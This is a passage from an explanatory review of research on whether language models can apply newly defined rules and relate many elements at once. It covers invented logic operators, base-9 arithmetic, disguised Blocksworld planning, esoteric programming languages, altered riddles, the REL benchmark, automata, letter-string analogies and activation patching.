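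Rao and colleagues describe the failure as a structural property of generating text one token at a time, because its rate hardly changed with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The model made 57 such errors in 900 attempts at the lowest setting and 51 at the highest. But when they reran the 31 original problems at the lowest setting, only 46% went wrong in the same way again, so chance plays a large part in which problems fail. Claude had almost no trouble at depth 8, and GPT-4o had none at depth 7. The failure looks more like a quirk of one model with one style of prompt than a general limit. It still matters for interpreting other tests, because a score based on final answers counts these 31 cases as failures of reasoning even though the model applied the rule correctly seven times in a row.

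### How new the operators are

None of these functions is new. QUEX is IF-THEN with its inputs swapped, DREM is "if and only if", and TARN is the NOR gate of computer hardware. The prompt also supplies the complete four-row truth table. A high score therefore shows that a model can attach a new name to a rule in its prompt and apply that rule up to ten times, using each result in the next step. This takes more than retrieval and is consistent with a general ability to use definitions, though on a small scale. It is little evidence that the model can apply rules that resemble nothing in its training data.

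Boolean logic has only sixteen operators on two inputs, which leaves almost no room for unfamiliar rules. With three truth values instead of two, a two-input truth table has nine rows, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible operators, most of which nobody has named. Rao and colleagues also suggest moving beyond Boolean logic, though their reason is that the best models already score close to 100%.

### Arithmetic with changed rules

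Changing a rule that the model has practiced millions of times makes a harder test than inventing a name, because an invented name has no earlier meaning to compete with its definition. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) gave models altered versions of familiar tasks, including addition in base 9, where a carry happens at nine instead of ten. The sum 14 + 57 is 71 in ordinary arithmetic but 72 in base 9. Only one number in the procedure changes, so anyone who understands carrying can adapt to it. The models of the time did substantially worse on the altered tasks, which suggested that part of their skill was tied to the usual version. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) used the same idea with bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing and so probably less strange to a model than base 9.

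Another method keeps the arithmetic and changes the symbols. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) replaced every digit and sign in addition problems with a word, and each prompt included a table of the substitutions. In the hardest version, the coded sum read as a question. With "what" for 3, "is" for 4, "France" for the plus sign and so on, 34825 + 6071 = becomes "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct answer is 40,896, but the wording could lead a model to answer "Paris".

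GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 always recognized that they had to add. The failures came from the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In the hardest version, o1 sometimes answered the question formed by the code words instead of adding. R1 was sometimes confused, meaning it either did the sum and then gave some other answer, as Claude did with its chains of operators, or never settled on an answer. When the code words were random or formed a plain statement, the four models attempted the sum about 99% of the time. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought may strengthen misleading associations. Two early reasoning models and a few sentences are weak evidence for that, but o1's answers are a clear case of a familiar question overriding an explicit instruction.

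Small models are more likely to fail when a new rule contradicts something they learned in training. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.8% on a balanced set of problems but 41.2% on problems whose premises contradicted known facts. A 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In their chains of thought, the models repeated what they had learned instead of reasoning from the premise in the prompt.

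*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) goes further and redefines the basic operations. It takes word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics questions, and gives each one its own meanings for +, −, × and ÷. For example, a + b might mean a + b − 2 in ordinary arithmetic, so that 3 + 4 is 5. The story and the order of the steps stay the same, but a memorized answer to the original question is almost certain to be wrong. This rules out simple retrieval, although the new operations are still combinations of ordinary ones.

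When a model has to work out a puzzle's rule for itself, finding the rule is a much bigger obstacle than unfamiliar symbols. *A2RBench* (2026) generates abstract puzzles from rules written as code. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39.3% of the puzzles that depend only on structure, and 34.8% after the researchers replaced symbols such as 0 with others such as "a". The replacement lowered the score by about five points, but the model failed on about 60% of the puzzles even with the original symbols.

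### Blocksworld in disguise

Planning has the longest record of tests with changed names. In the planning puzzle Blocksworld, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of the actions and relations, such as "stack" and "on top of", with unrelated words but keeps every legal move. A conventional planning program solves both versions equally well because it works only with the formal rules.

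For several years, language models solved few block-stacking problems when the usual words were replaced to disguise them. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain version, and no ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised one. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt included a translation back into the usual words. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Because the disguised set had been public since 2022, Valmeekam and colleagues also made a version with random strings for names, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of it. It may have done better on the older set because that set was in its training data, but the researchers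 also changed the prompt format for the new version.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) showed how the decline builds up in an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B. They gave it the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a larger share of the names with meaningless tokens each time.

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
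| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same throughout, so the names must have caused the drop. Qwen never refused to answer, but it produced more and more actions that were malformed or illegal in the current position. With 40 problems, the differences between neighboring rows could easily be chance, but the fall from top to bottom is probably real. The prompt allowed only the final list of actions in the reply, so part of the effect may again come from the model doing too little working before it answered.

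Newer models have mostly closed this gap, though the scores need careful interpretation. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025, since updated with models from 2026), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without help and that GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. GPT-5.4's score is weak evidence that disguised names cause difficulty, because the same model solved only 49.3% of the logistics problems and 21.3% of the "depots" problems, which have ordinary names. The smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% over the four planning tasks, against about 28% for GPT-5.4, most likely because GPT-5.4 ran with little or no reasoning. A language model also graded the answers, and when it graded GPT-5.4's disguised problems three times, the scores differed by up to six points.

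The best evidence comes from a harder test with stricter checks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and used a separate program to verify every plan. They then replaced all the names with random strings and ran the tasks again.

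| Model | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The strongest conventional planner in the comparison solved 234 tasks in both versions, so Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it on problems with no meaningful words. When the names changed, GPT-4.1 lost 100% of the tasks it had solved, DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%, GPT-5 lost 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. Gemini needed longer chains of thought to do this, and some reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

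Gemini's reasoning traces show that it regularly recognized the disguised domain in four of the eight cases, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and could then have used a strategy it had learned for that domain. If this were the main reason for its success, the disguise should have lowered its score far more in the four domains it never identified. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 where it recognized the domain and from 141 to 134 where it didn't. Corrêa and colleagues reasonably conclude that recall of known domains can't account for the result. The domains are still old ones, though, and a model trained on many planning problems may have learned strategies that work across domains without having to identify them.

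### Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming languages that almost nobody uses change the rules more. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five languages deliberately designed to be awkward. Brainfuck has eight commands that act on a tape of memory cells. A Befunge-98 program is a grid in which execution can travel in any direction. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds everything out of functions, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. The prompt included full documentation for the language.

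The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the other languages, the best result was nine problems (11.2%), which GPT-5.4 solved in Befunge-98 at its highest reasoning setting, when it could see the interpreter's error messages and try again up to five times. Every problem solved in these languages came from the easiest quarter of the set, and no model solved any in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

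When GPT-5.4 failed in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, its code usually ran but did the wrong thing, for example by moving one memory cell too far. In the other three languages, between 70% and 100% of its attempts failed before running because the code broke basic syntax rules, even though the prompt included those rules. This failure was much worse than any in the truth-table tests.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to scarce training data. GitHub has 684,596 projects tagged Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. But these languages are also much harder to write in. They can express any computation that Python can, but they need more code to do it. Adding two numbers in Python takes a plus sign, while in Brainfuck it takes a loop that counts one cell down as it counts another up. Scarcity alone also doesn't explain why models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86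 tagged projects, and failed completely in Whitespace, which has 125. Testing human programmers who had only the documentation would help separate the two causes, and they would probably score low on the harder problems.

Later work by the same group suggests that the models had the algorithms but lacked a way to express them in an unfamiliar language. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra), coding agents that could run programs as they worked adapted by writing programs to generate the unfamiliar code, as a human programmer might. An ordinary program, rather than the model, then applies the language's strange rules. The agents' success therefore shows that the model can describe those rules exactly, but not that it can apply them by itself over a long stretch of code.

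### Familiar problems with one condition changed

The tests so far state their new rules explicitly. Others change a detail of a well-known problem without mentioning the change. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024), turned GSM8K questions into templates to be filled with new names and numbers. Models did worse when only the numbers changed. They did worse still when the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were a bit smaller than average. Models often subtracted the five. Rao and colleagues cite drops of up to 65% from this work. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the design has been widely copied.

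*The Riddle Riddle*, from June 2026, applies the idea to newer models. In one of its 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Each of the nine models answered every riddle ten times in both its original and altered versions. *The Riddle Riddle* also tested 100 adults, who each answered six questions on paper.

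| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People often missed the trick in a genuine riddle, while most models answered as if there were a trick when there was none. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from interpreting questions inventively when a literal reading was enough. The scoring accepted any answer that made logical sense, including some inventive ones.

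Models seem to give a riddle's well-known answer even when the question has been altered. Memorization was measured by how well a model could reproduce a riddle from its opening words. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for genuine riddles and by 0.76 for altered ones. If memorization only helped with the originals, it would not lower the odds on the altered versions.

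None of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. Rao and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed a new definition far better when it could write out its steps, which suggests that these limits affect the scores. The scores therefore reflect immediate answers and can't show whether a reasoning model would detect the change if it could recheck the question before answering.

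The comparison with people also has a weakness, because the models knew many of the riddles well, while nearly all the people were reading them for the first time. The study excluded human responses when the person already knew the riddle, and this removed only eight of 600. People who know the riddles might make the same mistake as the models. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know that the ark was Noah's.

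### Mistaking the change for a misprint

A reader might reasonably take an altered riddle for a misquoted one. Someone who asks how a cowboy could ride in on Sunday, stay a night and leave on Monday seems to have got the riddle wrong, and a helpful listener might answer the question they meant to ask. A similar defense could be made for a model that uses the irrelevant clause in *GSM-Symbolic*, because people who write exercises rarely mention that some kiwis are small unless the size matters.

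*The Riddle Riddle* considers the related objection that expecting a trick in text that looks like a riddle is statistically rational, because such text nearly always contains one. The paper replies that the models still did not check whether this particular question needed a trick. This reply is fair if a model never detected the change to the puzzle, but not if it detected the change and treated it as an error to correct.

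The link with memorization doesn't show whether a model was misled by the original wording or took the altered riddle for a misquotation, because both require knowing the original. The models' single-sentence explanations left little room to remark that the riddle seems to contain an error. A cleaner test would state that the wording is exact, or would first ask the model whether anything in the riddle looks unusual. Some of the altered riddles are hard to mistake for slips, though. One original asks which is largest, a circle, a square or a triangle, and the answer is "triangle" because it has the most letters. The altered version offers a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle, and nobody would add those sizes by accident.

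The misprint defense does not apply to tests that state their rules. A prompt that gives a truth table for QUEX or a full set of planning rules makes the writer's intent clear, and the strongest models now do as well or nearly as well on these tests when the names are new. Even with riddles, memorizing the original does not always lead to the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but Claude looked for a trick in about 78% of the altered versions and Gemini in about 3%.

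## Tests of relations that bind many elements at once

Each made-up operator in the truth-table tests takes two inputs, so a model can work through a long chain by keeping one result and reading one new value at a time. Other problems are harder to split up, such as the puzzle about Ann, Bill and Claire, where no single clue is enough to place anyone in a house. If language models can relate only a few things at a time, they could fail at problems like this even when the text is short and the rules are familiar.

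### Relational complexity

*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) argues that human reasoning is limited much more by how many variables a person must relate in a single step than by how many items are in view. The number of things a relation links is called its arity. "Bigger than" links two things, addition links three (two numbers and their sum), and a proportion such as a/b = c/d links four.

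The relational complexity of a task is the arity of its hardest step, assuming the least demanding strategy available. Counting the peas in a box may take hundreds of steps, but each one needs only the count so far and the next pea. Compare this puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? It mentions very few things, but people find it frustrating because its parts mean little until they are put together. (The answer is Wednesday.)

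Halford and colleagues estimate that adults can handle about one four-way relation at a time. For anything more complex, people break the task into steps or treat several variables as one, as when "speed" stands for distance divided by time. A language model can also break up a task by using a chain of thought, so a relation that is complex for a person need not be complex for a model. Even for people, the number of elements a relation binds may not fully explain how hard a task is. *To appraise developmental difficulty or mental demand, relational complexity is not enough* (1998), a reply in the same journal issue, used the Tower of Hanoi and other tasks as counterexamples.

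Matrix puzzles, the intelligence-test items in which one cell of a grid of shapes is missing, show the difference between complexity and size. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three. In the easiest, the solver has to find a shape identical to a template, such as a solid upright triangle, so there is one thing to keep in mind and the complexity is 1. In the next, the missing shape follows from either its row or its column, so the two known cells in one line are enough to find it and the complexity is 2. In the hardest, the shape has to satisfy both the row rule and the column rule, so the solver needs two cells from each and the complexity is 4. Adding cells doesn't necessarily raise the complexity. A 30-by-30 grid in which every row repeats a single number has 900 cells and a complexity of 1.

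### Number puzzles in REL

Fesser and colleagues built REL, a benchmark that varies relational complexity in algebra, biology and chemistry, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

The algebra part has 3,500 matrix puzzles made of numbers, some of them three-dimensional. The prompt shows the grid with one number missing and offers eight answers, so guessing would score 12.5%. It doesn't give the rule. These are the average scores over all grid sizes, from the project page, *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*:

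| Rule | Complexity | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each row repeats one number | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each row goes up or down by a fixed amount | 2 | 96.6% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Each row has the same n numbers in a new order | n | 79.8% | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| The last number in a row is the sum of the others, some with a minus sign | n | 28.0% | 23.6% | 16.8% |
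| Each number is the sum of four earlier ones (3D) | 4 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| Each number is the sum of five earlier ones (3D) | 5 | 59.4% | 50.8% | 54.2% |
| Each number is the sum of its neighbors modulo 7 (3D) | 6 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 10.8% |

On the first two rules, accuracy was at least 91% even on 30-by-30 grids. On grids of that size with reordered rows, Claude and Gemini fell to chance. On the row sums, only GPT-5.2 beat chance on nine-by-nine grids, scoring 21%, and every model failed on larger ones. Fesser and colleagues conclude that the models struggle because of the arity of the relation, not a shortage of reasoning steps.

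The details of the puzzles suggest other causes. One example of the four-number rule has a first layer with rows 3, 6, 5; 4, 8, 9; and 1, 7, 9. The second layer has rows 13, 24, 29; 17, 25, 31; and 17, 22 and a missing number. Each number in the second layer is the sum of the whole column below it plus the number to the left of the cell directly below (for the first column, this wraps around to the end of the row). The missing number is therefore 5 + 9 + 9 + 7 = 30. Applying the rule takes three additions, but finding it is much harder, because there are 126 ways to choose four numbers from the nine in the first layer and the solver doesn't know that the rule uses four.

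Accuracy on this rule rose from 56–64% on the smallest grids to 77–87% on the largest, and accuracy on the five-number rule rose too. The arity stayed the same, but a larger grid gives more examples of the rule, so inferring the rule was probably a large part of the difficulty.

The row sums have a similar problem. In one puzzle the rows are 723, 38, 761; 152, 204, 356; and 233, 279 and a missing number, which is 512. Here the first two numbers in each row add up to the third, but in general each column except the last can be either added or subtracted, and the solver has to find out which. A three-by-three grid allows four patterns of signs, a nine-by-nine grid allows 256, and a 30-by-30 grid allows more than 500 million. Treating the rows as a system of equations avoids trying every pattern, but that is a long calculation too. The work therefore grows much faster than the arity.

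With the reordered rows, Claude often went back and forth among several possible rules until it ran out of tokens. Fesser and colleagues report that when it did settle on a rule, it was usually the right one, and Claude could then almost always find the missing number. Its failures therefore don't seem to come from an inability to relate many numbers at once.

The clearest counterexample comes from a side experiment with five-digit numbers, in which the rule with the higher complexity was much easier. The GPT model scored 91.2% on nine-by-nine grids with reordered rows, which have a complexity of 9, but only 24.8% on three-by-three row sums, which have a complexity of 3. Claude scored 75.2% and 20.8%.

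The neighbor rule, which nobody solved, may not be the most complex. It uses six neighbors in the paper's main text, but the algorithm in the appendix adds only four, all in the same layer. If the puzzles follow the algorithm, this rule has the same arity as the four-number rule, so its difficulty must come from something else, such as having to guess the "modulo 7".

### Biology and chemistry

The biology task gives the model DNA sequences from many groups of organisms, or taxa, along with their family tree. Sometimes distant relatives share a stretch of DNA that they did not inherit from a common ancestor. The model has to decide whether this has happened and name exactly the taxa involved. Fesser and colleagues measure relational complexity by the number of these taxa. Average accuracy across the three models fell from 35% with 4 taxa to 1% with 25.

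An answer counts as correct only if the whole list is right, and this alone could cause the decline. If a model finds each taxon independently with probability 0.77, it gets a list of n taxa right with probability 0.77ⁿ, just as errors compound over the moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

| Taxa to find | Actual average | 0.77ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 13% | 7% |
| 15 | 6% | 2% |
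| 20 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 1% | 0.1% |

Actual accuracy fell more slowly than this calculation predicts, so it could have dropped this much even if each taxon got no harder to find as the list grew. The calculation is crude, because real errors are not independent and models also name taxa that don't belong. But Gemini often found part of the group and left out the rest. Giving credit for partly correct lists would show whether the models were getting worse at finding taxa or just had more chances to miss one.

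Fesser and colleagues describe the decline as consistent and monotonic, but this is true only from four taxa up. The average was 15% with two taxa and 30% with three. A stretch of DNA shared by two sequences is probably harder to notice among dozens of others, even though there are fewer sequences to relate.

They also gave a model explicit steps to follow, which raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with 4 taxa and from 15% to 25% with 10, but left it at 5% with 25. They infer that the model cannot bind many elements at once, even with a procedure. That is possible, but the list of taxa is just as long with explicit steps, so its length could also explain the failure.

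In a second biology task, the model has to work out how a set of mutations in a protein interact. On three of the task's data sets, GPT-5.2 scored 81% to 83% with two mutations, 28% to 35% with three, 40% to 47% with four and 13% to 16% with five. Accuracy again doesn't fall steadily. Each added mutation also doubles the number of rows in the table the model has to read, so the task can't separate the effect of arity from that of table size.

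The chemistry tasks present molecules in a text notation. In one, the model must decide whether all the molecules in a list have the same formula. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.7%, Claude 70.7% and GPT-5.2 50.1%, which is no better than chance. In another, the model must find the largest fragment that all the molecules share, and the average score was about 38%. Fesser and colleagues give both tasks a complexity of 2, because a solver can go down the list comparing each molecule with a single formula or fragment. Accuracy on the formula task rose from 56% with 5 molecules to 71% with 50, which is good evidence that more items do not always make a task harder.

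But the same reasoning weakens their case for giving row sums a complexity of n. Someone adding up a row also needs only the total so far and the next number, so by Halford's definition each step relates three things, however long the row is. Models can do this over many steps, as GPT-5 did in the word-adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues. GPT-5 was given the values and told to add them, though, whereas the models in REL first had to work out the signs.

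The third chemistry task gives the model some of the molecules with a certain formula and asks for all the others, 29 on average. The models found 26% of them. When Fesser and colleagues provided RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit, the model found only 9.4%. They take this as a sign that reading the notation was not the main obstacle. However, the model with the toolkit was GPT-5.4, and the closest comparison is GPT-5.2 without it, which found about 13%, so both the model and the toolkit changed. GPT-5.4's proposals were also correct more often, 64% against 41% when the prompt listed fewer than 20 molecules and 47% against 19% when it listed 40 or more. GPT-5.4 seems to have proposed fewer molecules and checked them better. The researchers made the answer key with a different program, Surge, which lists every molecule with a given formula. Giving the model Surge would have better tested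 whether listing the molecules was the problem.

### Separating arity from the amount of work

Fesser and colleagues conclude that extra computation barely helps the models. When they raised the limit on chains of thought from 4,096 to 8,192 to 16,384 tokens, the GPT model's accuracy on nine-by-nine row sums rose from 15.2% to 16.8% to 17.6%. On the smallest grids with the four-number rule, it rose from 64.8% to 68.0%. These small gains suggest that the models' errors are not simply due to a lack of computation.

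The range is too narrow for that conclusion. In the planning tests with random names, some of Gemini's answers reached a limit four times as high. Trying all 256 sign patterns on one row would take roughly 15,000 tokens, at about 60 tokens per attempt. Trying all 16,384 patterns for a 15-by-15 grid would take around a million. A model with a better method would need fewer tokens, but it would first have to find that method within the same limit.

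A better experiment would state the rule in the prompt and vary arity and the amount of work independently. It could use clues about whether the number of true statements is odd or even. "An even number of A, B and C are true" links three statements, and knowing whether A is true reveals nothing about B until C is known. "A and B are both true or both false" links only two. Researchers could write puzzles with each kind of clue and match them for length, number of statements and steps in the shortest solution. If accuracy still fell as the clues linked more statements, arity itself would be an obstacle. If accuracy depended only on the number of steps, arity would matter only because it usually adds work.

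The experiment should also compare immediate answers with answers after a chain of thought. A model that writes out its steps could handle a six-way clue by going through the statements one at a time and noting whether the count so far is odd or even. If the effect of arity vanished with written steps, that would mean the steps do for models what breaking up a task does for people. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) uses prompts containing relations among three to six elements and compares the true groupings with groupings that scramble the same words. It applies this control to the internal states of networks, but the same control would work for their answers.

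### Logic grids

Logic-grid puzzles instead get harder as the number of possible arrangements grows. The puzzle about Ann, Bill and Claire has only six. A puzzle with five houses and five properties to assign to each, such as owner, pet and drink, has (5!)⁵, or about 25 billion. But a typical clue, such as "Ann lives next door to Bill", still links two things.

*ZebraLogic* (2025) tested models on 1,000 of these puzzles. It measured difficulty by the number of possible arrangements and by the number of conflicts, or dead ends, that Z3, a standard program for solving constraints, had to back out of. Accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles got harder, and past a certain point most models could solve almost none of them. Accuracy still declined when a puzzle counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right. Both measures track how much searching a puzzle takes, so a puzzle can become very hard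 without any clue linking more things.

That test used models that are now old, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1. But newer models still have trouble with many interacting conditions, as GPT-5.5 did in *MathConstraint* when it worked without Python.

Adding items can lower accuracy even when the relation stays simple. *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) gave models lists of facts that each link two people or objects, such as which of two things is heavier, and asked questions that required combining several facts. Every model's accuracy fell as the number of people or objects grew, though less for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro than for weaker models. This is the opposite of REL's result on chemical formulas, and the reason may be that a solver can check a list of formulas in any order but must find the right fact at each step in a chain of comparisons.

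### Unseen automata

Finite automata are machines with a fixed number of states that recognize regular languages. After each symbol it reads, the machine looks up its next state in a table, and its final state determines whether it accepts the string. Designing an automaton is a constraint problem because a single table has to satisfy every requirement for every possible string.

In January 2026, Shelat, Raval and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash on this task in *Beyond Memorization*. All three models solved a textbook problem that asks for an automaton accepting strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last symbol is "a". They all failed a new version, in which the fourth-to-last symbol has to be "a" and "bb" must not appear before any "a". Gemini's automaton accepted "aaa", which is too short to have a fourth-to-last symbol.

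In the full results, the models scored between 84% and 90% on 90 problems with published solutions. On 180 new problems, GPT-5.1 scored 20.7%, Gemini 29.3% and Grok 59.1%. Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on the familiar problems came mainly from memorization.

The new problems were also bigger. The example changes both the position of the "a" and the rule about "bb", and the smallest automaton has 8 states for the textbook version and 17 for the new one. Many of the other new problems came from random automata whose descriptions have several levels of nesting, and Shelat and colleagues classed 74 of the 180 as hard. To show that unfamiliarity caused the failures, they would need familiar and new problems with automata of about the same size.

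The models' mistakes are better evidence of pattern reuse. One expression describes strings of at least two symbols that end in "a". A model interpreted it as "ends with a", a much more common exercise, and ignored the length condition. Hints fixed most mistakes on easy problems, but on hard ones, 39% to 54% of failures remained after three rounds of hints, the last of which gave the exact location of the error. If these failures were only slips, the hints should have fixed more of them.

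The prompt also made a large difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered every model's score slightly, but asking Gemini to try four standard construction methods raised its score from 29.3% to 54.0%. So Gemini could apply methods that it did not use on its own. Grok often ran out of time with the four-method prompt, and Shelat and colleagues counted those attempts as failures.

### Letter-string analogies

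An analogy relates four things. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward by one. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 problems like this one, along with matrix puzzles written as text. GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students in most settings. They concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained to do so.

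The ordinary alphabet appears very often in training text, so GPT-3 could have succeeded by reusing familiar sequences. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested this by moving 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet out of order, or by replacing the letters with symbols. The prompt showed the new alphabet in full. On simple problems, people did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply. On more complex problems, both people and models did poorly with any alphabet.

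The item below comes from the 2024 preprint of Webb and colleagues' reply. The scrambled alphabet begins with x y l k w b f z t. Next comes n, then the run j r q a h v g m, and finally the other eight letters. If "q a h v" changes to "q a h m", what should "k w b f" change to? Only the last letter changes, moving forward two places from v past g to m. The same move takes f past z to t, so the answer is "k w b t". A solver who assumes the usual step of one place would answer "k w b z".

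The published version, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025), argues that models fail on such items because they are bad at counting positions in a list. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems when it could not run code, and did about as well as people when it could. It wrote the code without being told to and used it only to find the position of each letter. Its score fell to 22.5% when it was told not to run code. GPT-4 could name the distance between two letters of the new alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

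This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had trouble locating letters, but weaker evidence that this was its only obstacle. Lewis and Mitchell had found that their models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets. An analogy with a step of one place requires little more than that, yet the models still did badly. The counting explanation is more convincing for steps of two places. Code also turns the letters into numbers, which converts an unfamiliar problem into a very familiar one. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that people also solve problems by recasting them in a form they know.

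Newer models have made much of this dispute outdated. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) reports results for five models on 1,200 problems with a scrambled alphabet.

| Model | Step of one place | Step of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
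| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study scored 51.5% on the problems with a step of two places, and every model except GLM-5.3 scored higher. Long and colleagues describe no code tool, so GPT-5.4 probably found the letters' positions in its chain of thought. The best model can therefore now solve these problems despite the scrambled alphabet. But the problems come from a set that has been public since 2023, and they all use the same alphabet, so contamination may have helped. Testing the models on a new alphabet would be an easy way to check. When Webb and colleagues did this for GPT-4 with code, its scores hardly changed.

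Some of the remaining errors may not be failures of reasoning. Suppose "x k l y w" changes to "x y l k w" in the alphabet above. The intended rule is to sort the letters, which turns "h r q a j" into "j r q a h". But swapping the second and fourth letters explains the example equally well and gives "h a q r j". In the preprint, 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors with code followed a valid alternative rule, including all ten errors on repairing a sequence with a step of two places. At that step size, three of the five newer models did worst on sequence repair, scoring 48%, 7% and 3%. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so we can't tell from their scores how many of the rejected answers correctly followed a different rule.

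## Evidence from inside the network and from the training text

Two models with the same score can compute their answers differently, just as looking up add(square(double(n)), 1) in the ten-entry table gives the same results as carrying out the three operations. Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine how it computes an answer, and those with access to its training text can estimate which documents the answer depends on.

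Networks trained for a single task are much easier to explain than models trained on general text. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer that adds whole numbers. The researchers verified its entire calculation, then inserted it into a larger untrained network and trained the combination to add and subtract. The combined network used much of the addition circuit (the part of the network that carries out addition) for both tasks.

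### Reading a value, then changing it

As a network processes a prompt, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a value from these activations, such as an intermediate total. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that value, but the network may not use it.

Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and measuring how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy one component's activations from the second run into the first. The effect is F(õ) − F(o), where F measures the output, o is the component's normal activation and õ is the replacement. In ablation, they remove the component instead. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these methods, calls such interventions the gold standard for finding the components responsible for a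 behavior.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have stored a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or it could have found the state first and then its capital. The researchers found Texas features in the model, where a feature is a pattern of activity that often matches a recognizable concept. When they replaced these with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

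The swap is good evidence that the model took two steps within a single pass, because a stored link from Dallas to Austin would not involve Texas. But the researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time, so for this one prompt the model both combined facts and used a shortcut.

### Adding 36 and 59

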